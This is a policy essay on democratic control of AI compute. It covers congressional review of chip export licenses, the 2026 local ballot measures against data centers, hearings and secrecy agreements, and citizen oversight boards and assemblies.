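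Lobbying is likely to increase, because companies would have more people to persuade. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying chips. Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Representative Bill Huizenga alleged that people were also being paid to criticize the AI Overwatch Act online. A committee still approved that bill 42 to 2, but a dispute over a single license would attract less attention, and Nvidia would need to persuade only a third of one house.

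Leaks are a more serious problem for the companies. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily said a company could sue over leaked license data, but its reputation would already have suffered. Lawful publication can do the same damage. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 percent and AMD's 7.7 percent on the day the House committee released its data. The whole market was down, and AMD also faced critical reports connected to a short seller, so the release explains at most part of these declines. Limiting a resolution to the buyer and the number of chips protects prices and technical details, but it doesn't help a company whose main secret is the buyer's name.

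### Votes on files the public cannot see

A congressional committee that can question officials about secret evidence is a proper accountability forum for BIS in Bovens's sense. But its review is not necessarily public accountability just because its members represent the public.

Voters also have to hold members of Congress to account, which requires knowing what those members decided. The AI Overwatch Act makes this harder because it never requires Congress to approve a license. If Congress doesn't act for 30 days, the sale can go ahead without any member having voted. Even when a resolution reaches the floor, only the two committees are sure to have received BIS's analysis. Most members would be relying on colleagues, and their constituents would have even less information.

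A law could instead forbid each sale until both houses had approved it. *Chadha* would allow this if the approval also went to the president. Every member would have to take a position, but Congress could not handle dozens of licenses a year this way, and buyers would wait months. Such votes might make sense for a few very large sales.

Publishing more of the file afterward would help voters more, with fewer drawbacks. The November release named buyers and quantities without any obvious loss of intelligence. It showed that BIS had approved all of Tencent's request and cut Alibaba's by 92 percent, but not why. It also came six months after the last approvals in the data, when Nvidia had already sold many of the chips. A committee could publish the same facts every three months, with brief reasons for each decision, while withholding prices and intelligence.

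More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, so some of them would probably use the information. The June text does not provide for publishing it. A resolution may name the buyer and the quantity, but the public would learn of a license in time to object only if a member of Congress had already decided to oppose it.

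## Votes and public hearings on data centers and chip factories

On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted directly on data centers, something nobody can do for a chip export license. The same day, voters across the country elected governors and members of Congress who will make many decisions about compute over the next few years. A ballot measure gives a clear answer to one question, but it can't adapt when a developer comes back with a smaller building or a better offer. An elected official can respond to the new proposal, and voters can later remove the official, though an election covers every issue at once.

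Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and at the same time recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. A recall lets voters judge a single decision more directly than an ordinary election does.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures, 40 of which ended in favor of new limits or requirements. Other trackers count 45 or 47. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally of at least 50 measures for the whole year, and 46 of the 47 decided by November 4 favored limits. The counts differ partly because trackers disagree about what counts as one measure. Ohio had 21 questions in 18 communities, and Wilmington alone voted on four zoning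 changes, which would account for the difference between those two numbers.

In the Midwest the most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Nine Ohio communities copied theirs from a statewide proposal by the campaign group Conserve Ohio. Urbana and Hubbard, also in Ohio, banned data centers outright with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it. Other measures imposed short moratoriums, required voter approval for future projects or only asked for residents' opinions.

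| Place | What the measure proposed or asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Prohibit data centers with a power demand above 25 megawatts | About 80% yes |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for any project over $450 million on two former car industry sites | 63% yes |
| Downe Township, New Jersey | Whether there is "support for data centers in Downe Township" | 87% no |
| Oxford County, Maine | Impose a "180-day moratorium on data center development and permitting" | 76% yes |
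| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review before the city approves large industrial projects | About 75% no |

The New Jersey and Maine figures come from Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*, which used Ballotpedia's results. In Janesville the unofficial count was 16,779 to 9,932, although the city had already let its agreement with a data center developer expire. PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026) notes that city staff had warned requiring a vote could deter large investors of any kind.

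The industry won only in Harwood, where the measure was one of the mildest because it mainly required public hearings. Construction of a large data center began there less than a month after the town's roughly 800 residents heard about it in September 2025. Before they voted, a councilman warned that the developer might take its land out of the city, which would then lose the tax revenue. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also reports a dispute about the ballot wording, which can affect how people vote. Michael Swartz, who had led the campaign for the measure, said that given the town's description of it, "even I would've voted no."

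Money seems to have mattered less. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from a group that opposes data centers, but the results would be striking even if the advantage were much smaller. Citizens started more than half of the measures by petition.

### What a local vote can settle

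Local votes are most effective when they decide how land is used. A city that controls its own zoning can keep a data center off a particular site or out of the city altogether.

Voters have less control over water and power. When residents of Edgerton, Kansas, petitioned to ban large data centers, the city sued to have the petition declared void. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is Edgerton, Kansas Suing Over a Data Center Petition?*, the city argued in part that it controls neither the proposed site's water, which comes from a separate district, nor its power, which comes from a state-regulated utility. A city can still prevent water and power use at a site by refusing the building, but it can't set the electricity rate or ration the water.

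Towns can restrict their own tax breaks by popular vote, but they cannot cancel tax breaks granted by the state. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, required a referendum on any future tax district above $10 million. In such a district, the city uses new property tax revenue to pay for development. The measure does not affect the data center that prompted the vote, which was already under construction, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters pass referendum giving them a voice*. In Ohio, Amazon, Meta and Google hold state contracts that exempt their data centers from sales tax until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, respectively, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026).

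Voters also can't decide who uses the chips or for what. A town could put a condition on use in its agreement with a developer, but it couldn't check compliance, since even the compute provider usually can't see what a customer is computing.

A cap on size does little to control use either. Based on Sastry and colleagues' power estimate for H100 chips, a data center within Trenton's cap might hold 15,000 of them, allowing for cooling. At 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days. The cap keeps very large data centers out of Trenton, as its supporters wanted, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a powerful model there.

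### Lawsuits and state overrides

On November 12, the developer Prologis sued Trenton over its measure. The company was building a 250-megawatt data center there, ten times the new limit. It argues that it has vested rights, the principle that an owner who has obtained approval and spent money in reliance on it may finish under the old rules. WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026) reports that the city issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, months before residents began collecting signatures.

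Prologis has a good fairness argument, at least for its early spending. It says it had spent more than $31 million by June 2026 and has now invested $42.3 million. The argument is weaker for the last $11 million or so, because by then the company could see that a petition was under way.

The residents who campaigned for the cap have asked to join the case because they don't trust the city to defend the measure. They say the city sided with Prologis in trying to keep it off the ballot, until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the vote. The city council also introduced legislation that would give residents financial benefits only if they voted the measure down, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026). The city says it will defend the case, but its officials now have to argue for a measure they opposed, which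 is a weakness of any citizens' initiative that depends on the government to carry it out.

Other communities never held a vote, or their bans did not last. Local governments have only the powers their state gives them, so opponents often argue that a community had no right to pass its ban.

- In Texas, Hood County dropped a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Hill County passed one but withdrew it a week after a developer sued, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* reports.
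- The Montana Supreme Court found that a citizens' initiative can't override a county's authority over land use planning, according to KTVQ's *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality of data-center initiative*.
- A Missouri judge ruled that residents of Independence could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, as Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records.

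A state legislature can also take the decision away from local governments. West Virginia has done so by law for data centers, and at least nine states have considered bills in the past two years to limit local control of data centers or AI, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers*. No state is known to have overridden a November measure. *Lame duck data center legislation?* (Henry, 2026) reports that legislative leaders in Ohio, where the most measures passed, were open to more regulation of data centers. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 amendment to the state constitution, which the legislature could not undo with an ordinary law.

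### Did the midterms give a mandate on AI?

Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy," and cite the NBC exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the poll's 56 percent figure combined the 23 percent of voters who called the issue "crucial" with the 33 percent who called it a "major" factor.

People could call several issues a crucial or major factor, and Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about nine in ten said this about the cost of living. In October, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 percent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh out of 16 issues. The election-day polls also don't provide much independent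 confirmation of one another, because the Associated Press, NBC, CBS, CNN and others jointly commissioned a single survey.

The larger difficulty is that candidates run on many issues at once. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising a moratorium on data centers, but her voters may have been thinking of gasoline prices. Most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but they mostly voted Republican because other issues mattered more to them.

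The best evidence that opposition to data centers helped Democrats in the midterms comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may well have moved some votes, but a correlation in one survey can't show how many, because people who already disliked the administration may have turned against data centers for that reason.

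The survey also asked people why they objected. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI or the industry. A vote against a project because of noise or higher electricity bills does not show whether the voter thinks Nvidia should sell H200s to China.

The midterms gave legislators strong grounds for protecting communities and electricity customers from the costs of data centers. The ballot measures are better evidence for this than the exit polls, because each measure dealt only, or almost only, with data centers. The case for a broader mandate is weak. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that range from making data centers disclose their water use to outlawing superintelligence, and no voter could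 have endorsed all of them by choosing one candidate. The new Congress may still pass any of these bills, since its members get their authority from winning office, but they can't say that voters have already decided the details.

### Electing the regulator

Electing an official to do a single job lets voters judge one issue separately from others. The closest American equivalent to an elected compute regulator is a utility commissioner, who helps decide what power companies may build and charge. About ten states elect their commissioners, and in most others the governor appoints them.

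Georgia elects its utility commissioners, and in November 2025 two Democrats defeated Republican incumbents on the commission. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" rate increases. According to AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), bills from the state's main utility, Georgia Power, had risen six times in two years, and the company wanted to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, primarily for data centers. Voters angry about this could vote against the commissioners without also voting against their governor or senator.

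But Republicans kept a majority on the five-member commission, which approved the expansion that December, before the winners took their seats.

Research offers some support for electing regulators. In a 2003 study, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared American states and found lower residential electricity prices where voters elected the utility commissioners. They argue that a governor who appoints commissioners can favor the utilities without losing many votes, because few people choose a governor on electricity policy, while elected commissioners are judged on that policy alone. But a commission that keeps prices too low may leave the utility without enough money to maintain its lines, and voters may not notice until years later.

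An elected compute commissioner would probably work best on issues with local costs, such as electricity rates, which voters see in their monthly bills. Chip licensing would be a poor fit because voters never see the license files, and many of the people a bad license could harm live abroad and have no vote. Chip companies would also have a strong reason to fund campaigns.

### Hearings and secrecy agreements

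Most data centers go ahead without a referendum. A developer asks a city council or county board for new zoning or a permit, and the officials decide after a public hearing. The officials don't have to do what the speakers want, so a hearing gives residents less power than a vote. But a hearing can bring out problems while the plans can still change, if residents know about it and have the facts about the project.

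Courts can void a rezoning when the public hearing was not properly advertised. In Prince William County, Virginia, officials approved a rezoning in December 2023 for 37 data centers on more than 2,100 acres. Twelve neighbors sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not advertised the hearing properly, according to InsideNoVa's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County* (2025). The ruling did not address whether the data centers were a good idea, but it gave the neighbors leverage they had lacked at the hearing.

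A properly advertised hearing is of little use if the public isn't told what the building is for. Pine Island, Minnesota, studied the environmental effects of a "technology center" and said it could not be more specific because the project had no end user, although it did have one, Google. The finished data center could need as much as 2,700 megawatts, more than the state's largest power plant can produce. In May 2026 a judge stopped construction so that a lawsuit over the study could proceed, as FOX 9's *Pine Island Google data center construction halted by court* reports.

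Some officials sign nondisclosure agreements about proposed data centers. In Pima County, Arizona, staff signed one in 2024 for a large data center known as Project Blue. In June 2025, the county's elected supervisors voted three to two to sell land for it while the intended user's name was still confidential. Records that reporters obtained soon afterward pointed to Amazon. Tucson's city council then unanimously refused to annex the site. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer redesigned the project to go ahead outside the city.

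Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy early on. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that Amazon is buying, and a competitor might take the site. The case is much weaker once elected officials have to vote, because by then the developer usually has an option on the land. A fair rule would let a company withhold its name during negotiations but require it to publish the expected power demand, water use and tax breaks well before any hearing. Ohio's main data center bill does much less. According to WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* (2026), its only provision on nondisclosure agreements restates existing law, which is that they don't override public records law.

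### Environmental review of fabs

Fabs need land, water and power too, but they get much more federal money than data centers do. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study a major project's environmental effects before funding it. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, often holds a hearing, and answers the comments in a final version. It may still fund a fab that the study shows would destroy a wetland, but opponents can sue over a poor study, and the delay can be expensive.

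In October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which Congress passed to keep federal environmental reviews from delaying fabs it was subsidizing. A subsidized fab is exempt from federal review if construction began by the end of 2024, if its federal aid consists only of loans or loan guarantees, or if the aid covers no more than about a tenth of the cost. Pollution permits and state reviews still apply. Because elected legislators made this choice in public, the exemption has more democratic legitimacy than most BIS rules. But neighbors of an exempt fab lose a chance to question the project, and the one-tenth limit favors the largest plants, since a given grant is a smaller share of a bigger budget.

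Micron's plan to build up to four memory chip fabs in Clay, New York, near Syracuse, at a cost of about $100 billion over some 20 years, went through the full process. Construction had not begun by the end of 2024, and the Commerce Department reviewed the project jointly with Onondaga County's industrial development agency. They published a draft study in June 2025, held a hearing in July and took comments for about seven weeks. That gave residents little time to read thousands of pages on a project that will fill in roughly 200 acres of wetland. Micron broke ground in January 2026.

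The county agency also grants Micron's local tax breaks. The county legislature appoints the agency's board members, so a resident who thinks the company got too much has to complain to a legislator who did not make the deal.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration bought just under 10 percent of Intel for about $8.9 billion. Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Congress had approved the grant program in 2022 but never voted on buying the shares.

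The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. These terms make it harder for politicians to run the company, but the government also loses a large shareholder's usual means of questioning managers. The Commerce Department made the agreement and holds the shares. Its inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and congressional committees can investigate how it handles the shares, but none of them can order it to sell.

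The Commerce Department holds a stake in Intel and, through BIS, also licenses exports by Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD. Nobody has shown that the stake influenced a license, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such influence without published reasons for licensing decisions. Moving the shares to a trustee outside the department, with a duty to report to Congress, would remove the conflict at little cost.

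### When the data center goes to the next county

Suppose a county votes down a data center and the developer builds it 20 miles away in a neighboring county. The first county avoids the noise and keeps its farmland but loses the tax revenue. Its residents may still help pay for the project's power lines, because utilities commonly spread the cost of new lines over all their customers. Maryland complained to federal regulators about $2 billion in such costs from the grid it shares with other states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas county passes data center ban for rural areas for a year*. If the two counties use the same river, both may also face a water shortage.

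Developers in Texas already choose rural land outside city limits because they face fewer rules there, according to the same article. The community a developer turns to next may also be poorer and accept worse terms. Capital B reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and an organizer in northern Florida told the publication that companies choose marginalized places. Rich communities could use their votes to push data centers onto people who are less able to refuse.

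Despite this, the first county should keep its vote, because its residents would still have to live beside the building. The second county needs the same right to refuse, and both need minimum standards that a developer can't escape by moving. Ohio's bill would set some of these standards by creating a separate electricity rate for data centers, regulating their water use and limiting local tax breaks to 50 percent.

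Whose vote should count depends on the issue. Neighbors have the best claim to decide about noise and land. Everyone who pays for the grid has a claim to help decide who pays for new power lines, through a state legislature or utility commission. People elsewhere who want cheaper AI services have an interest too. The all-affected principle would give all these groups some influence, but they don't all need a vote on the same question.

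Local votes have so far blocked very little data center construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. This weakens critics' objection that local votes let a small group block what many people need. It is also unclear whether the wider public wants these projects, since most Americans oppose having a data center near them and most midterm voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

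The objection could become stronger. The 2.3 gigawatts were counted before the November measures had time to work, and people who oppose a data center in their own town may still want the services it provides. If every town refused for sensible local reasons, the country could end up with less compute than most people wanted. Bans also help companies that already have data centers. According to the National Law Review article, existing facilities will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents, which voters who distrust big technology companies may not want.

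A state might be justified in overriding a local vote, as states sometimes do for power lines. The case is stronger for chip factories than for data centers, because few sites have the land, water and power a chip factory needs, while a data center can usually be built elsewhere. The legislature should have to vote openly on the override, explain why the region needs the capacity, and let the town keep its tax revenue and its rules on noise and water. A blanket law against local regulation meets none of these conditions.

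Many communities might agree to a data center on the right terms. One Pennsylvania town offered to approve a project if the developer met 43 conditions on matters such as noise, water, and the eventual removal of the building. The developer called them "too difficult." It had less reason to accept them if another town might ask for less.

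## Citizen oversight bodies and publicly owned compute

Residents can vote on a data center because they know where it will stand and roughly what it will cost them. They know much less about a chip license, because its file stays secret unless a committee of Congress votes to publish it. A small group of citizens could study these files on the public's behalf. A government could also buy its own computers and decide openly who gets to use them.

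### Who sits on a citizen body and what it can do

A citizens' assembly consists of people chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. A president or minister usually appoints the members of a civilian oversight board for their expertise. Other bodies give seats to groups such as chip companies, unions and civil liberties organizations, which send their own representatives. A lottery is the hardest of these methods for a company to influence. Group representation gives the most influence to people who already have an organization.

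The power of these bodies varies too. If a body can only advise BIS, its influence depends on whether BIS is willing to listen. A body with a right to inspect can demand files and question officials, but it can't change the decision. A body with a power of delay might hold up a license for 30 days, and one with a power of decision could refuse the sale. Laypeople sometimes have more power than experts, since criminal juries decide cases and many expert boards only advise.

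### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of numbered levels for how much power an authority has handed over. The scale starts with an organization that can decide alone in some area, and the level depends on which parts of the decision a democratic process has taken over. A process counts as democratic if the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage, as in an election or an assembly chosen by lot. The numbered levels are borrowed from self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the software.

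The authors illustrate the levels with rules on how AI systems may persuade people. The last column here applies them to chips instead.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Chip licensing at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | BIS sets the criteria and grants licenses alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it | BIS asks an assembly about sales to China and uses the answer as it likes |
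| L2 | Produces a finished decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it under a procedure fixed beforehand | An assembly writes the criteria, and BIS may reject them only on listed grounds |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit, if it is feasible | BIS must apply the assembly's criteria |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition is met | A new assembly meets whenever BIS proposes to license a faster class of chip |
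| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Citizen bodies set their own remits and procedures |

The level measures only how much power a process has. Thirteen separate dimensions cover its quality, such as whether participants represent the public, know enough, and can resist manipulation. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches L4 although Meta did not design it to represent anyone. Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for an AI model, reached only L1. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a poor process can commit an authority to a bad decision.

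BIS licensing is at L0. Other departments can object to a license, but they belong to the same executive branch. Taking comments on a rule moves BIS toward L1, although a chip company with a legal department is better able to comment than a citizen who may never have heard of the rule. BIS doesn't get a higher rating for the fact that an elected Congress passed ECRA, because that standard would put almost every agency in a democracy at the same level and make the scale useless for comparing them.

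None of the framework's levels describes a citizen board that could block a license, although such a board would hold considerable power. At L2, citizens make proposals that the authority may veto. The AI Overwatch Act would instead let elected representatives veto the authority's proposals.

### A board that reviews licenses a year later

A compute board could consist of 60 people chosen by lot. Each year it would receive the chip license applications that BIS decided 12 months earlier, with intelligence about particular buyers removed. The board would assess whether BIS treated similar buyers alike and used sensible criteria.

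The delay makes the files less sensitive, but it also prevents the board from stopping a sale. If members concluded that BIS should have blocked the sale of 75,000 chips to a Chinese company, the chips might already be running in China. The board could influence later sales only through the next year's criteria.

If the board only published a report, it would be at L1, even if a statute required it to meet every year. L4 is only for binding processes, so a fixed schedule would not raise the board's level. The schedule would still be useful, because BIS could not avoid scrutiny after an embarrassing year by declining to convene the board.

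L2 looks like the best fit. BIS would have to adopt the board's criteria unless it published a reason from a short list, such as a conflict with a treaty. At L3, members would bind BIS to criteria they had written without seeing the intelligence. The US Constitution also requires officials who exercise significant federal authority to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, so members of a board whose decisions bound BIS probably could not be chosen by lottery. At L2, the Under Secretary who runs BIS would formally adopt the criteria and be accountable for them.

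### Three proposals that could extend to compute

Three recent proposals would give citizens more than an advisory role in governing AI. None includes measures for chip licenses, data centers or large computations, so every application to compute below goes beyond what they contain.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, the members would choose three "constitutions," documents that set out the values a developer trains its models to follow. AI companies and research organizations could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, would analyze the candidate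 constitutions but not choose among them.

A similar council could choose among complete sets of license criteria. Lay members would find choosing easier than drafting, but whoever wrote the options would hold much of the power. Commerce would also be briefing the council on licenses that Commerce itself issues. And the council's decisions would be harder to avoid, because a developer can forgo federal contracts but an exporter can't ship controlled chips without a license.

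The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) proposes that citizens and officials share power continuously. It requires that citizens have some decision-making authority, some control of the agenda, and regular meetings over months or years. Its best example is Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million, where more than 14,000 people a year took part in meetings that set priorities for over a tenth of the city budget. The chapter links this arrangement to less corruption and less political use of public money.

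One argument for co-governance is that residents know things about their area that officials would find hard to learn. This applies well to data centers, where a standing residents' board could decide how to spend a developer's payments to a town and check each year whether the developer had kept its promises on noise. The argument is weaker for chip licenses, because ordinary Americans have no local knowledge of a buyer in Shenzhen. The chapter also weakens its own definition by accepting "something akin to notice-and-comment" as one possible mechanism, although people who comment on a rule have no authority to decide it.

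Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, match citizens' power over language models to the risk. Low-risk systems would get public comments and hearings, and medium-risk systems would get citizen panels. For high-risk systems, groups with a stake in the outcome would share the decision and could veto it. The paper also proposes a severity score for incidents, based on impact (I), ease of exploitation (E), how easily the harm could be repeated (R) and how many people are exposed (X). Each runs from 0 to 1, and each group chooses weights that add up to 1:

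score = w(I) × I + w(E) × E + w(R) × R + w(X) × X

Suppose a regulator used this score to sort chip sales into the three tiers, and rated one sale 0.9 for impact, 0.2 for exploitation, 0.3 for repetition and 0.4 for exposure. The sale scores 0.45 with equal weights. A group that cares mostly about impact might weight it at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 each, which would raise the score to 0.72. The sale could then count as medium risk for one group and high risk for another, so whoever combined the groups' weights would effectively decide whether citizens got a veto.

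The scheme includes industry among its seven groups and does not exclude it from the vetoes. Applied to chip licenses, the scheme could give Nvidia a formal say over its own sales. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that they have no clear way to identify community representatives or establish their legitimacy.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI in Switzerland and Belgium

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and drafted and voted on proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the 20 resulting proposals, which include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. None covers chips or access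 to computing power, though one would provide lasting public funding for AI research.

The organizers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177, about 2.5 percent of those invited, were willing and able to attend. These volunteers were better educated than the other people who answered and less likely to place themselves on the political right. A weighted draw corrected some of this, reducing the share of university graduates from 49 percent of the volunteers to 38 percent of the final group. The draw could not correct for traits that the organizers did not measure, such as an unusual interest in AI.

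The assembly has had no reported effect on policy. No public authority had promised to act on the proposals, and the center was still exploring how they might contribute to later debates when it published them in February 2026.

The assembly's design also shows how much an organizer can matter. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the opening lecture and spoke again on the second day, and the assembly then named EPFL among the institutions that should get lasting funding. Nothing suggests that anyone steered the members, who rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But a compute board that got most of its briefings from BIS would also be relying on an institution with an interest in its conclusions, and the stakes would be higher.

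Belgium held a larger panel while it chaired meetings of EU ministers in 2024. Agence Europe (2024) reports that the organizers sent 16,000 invitations to fill 60 places. The panel met over three weekends from February to April and, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, agreed on nine key messages. Members were especially concerned about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, two topics that Press Club Brussels describes as missing from EU policy or insufficiently covered by it.

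The European Parliament approved the AI Act, the most important AI law of that year, on March 13. The panel had not yet finished, so it could not have changed the law. Democracy Technologies explains that the organizers had asked for a general vision of AI's future, not views on any particular law. The panel may still have influenced later thinking.

According to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, having made a similar recommendation in its first interim report.

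### The board that lost its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest American model for civilian inspection of secret decisions. It reviews counterterrorism programs, including surveillance. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. They can read classified files and publish reports, but they can't stop a program.

Much of the board's best-known work concerns Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits the board with a major role in exposing violations. Members also disagreed publicly. The board's then chair told The Record that three of the five members attached separate statements to its 2023 report on the law.

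On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the president removed them. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without one it could not open or close projects, although staff could continue work that the full board had approved. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc said that the board's most advanced unfinished investigation concerned biometrics in airport security.

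LeBlanc and Felten sued. A judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling on July 1, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that orders wrongly protecting such appointees from the president "sever a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President." In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports. When the case returned to the appeals court that November, the members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it intended the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's own office, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026).

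The appeals court's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for an agency that makes policy, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. It is less persuasive for a board that only inspects and reports. Voters need the board's reports to judge the president, and those reports are less useful if they come only from people the president chose to keep.

In April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published a report that largely praised the law. FBI searches of the collected data for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The staff warned that the FBI might be missing threats because it hesitated to search. The drop might also mean that the FBI had stopped making improper searches. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as one member's work, while the board's spokesperson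 said that staff had followed rules the full board adopted in 2024. The staff may be right about the law's value, but the board no longer had any member who could publish a dissent.

Congress could protect a compute board from the president by placing it in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The board could then read license files and report on them, but it could not refuse a license, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A U.S. compute board with the power to decide on licenses therefore probably could not be independent of the president.

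### Expertise, consent and secrecy

Lay members would be poor judges of whether a Malaysian company is a front for a Chinese one. They could better judge how much risk of military use the country should accept in return for export revenue, because that question has no technical answer. Experts could estimate the risk and citizens could set the limit, though the two tasks are hard to separate when the experts also choose which facts to present. A board that had to write license criteria would also need something closer to Frazier's three months than to the Swiss assembly's four days. Four days were enough to set priorities, but most of the assembly's proposals were too general to apply to a real case.

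A deeper objection is that nobody authorized the assembly members to decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if an assembly's decisions bind the public, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Supporters usually reply that the members resemble the public, but Lafont answers that once members have studied and debated the subject, they no longer think like the people they resemble. The Swiss results support this, since members viewed AI significantly more favorably when they left than when they arrived.

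Although voters don't choose BIS officials either, those officials answer to a president whom voters can remove. Voters have no similar control over assembly members, who return to private life when their work ends. Lafont's objection seems right for assemblies that make binding decisions but much weaker for those that only advise, and she herself supports assemblies that challenge official policy or draw attention to neglected issues. This is another reason to prefer L2 for the imagined board, because an official would still have to adopt its criteria.

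A citizen board could review licenses even when some of the information is secret. Jurors in American criminal trials may see classified evidence without a security clearance, so there is precedent for giving randomly chosen people access to some secrets. However, a trial involves only a little such evidence, and the judge and lawyers have usually reduced it beforehand. A board reviewing hundreds of licenses would see far more. If members needed clearances, the executive branch would run the background checks and could exclude people it disliked. It would be simpler to give the board redacted files and have a few cleared inspectors confirm that the redactions hid nothing important.

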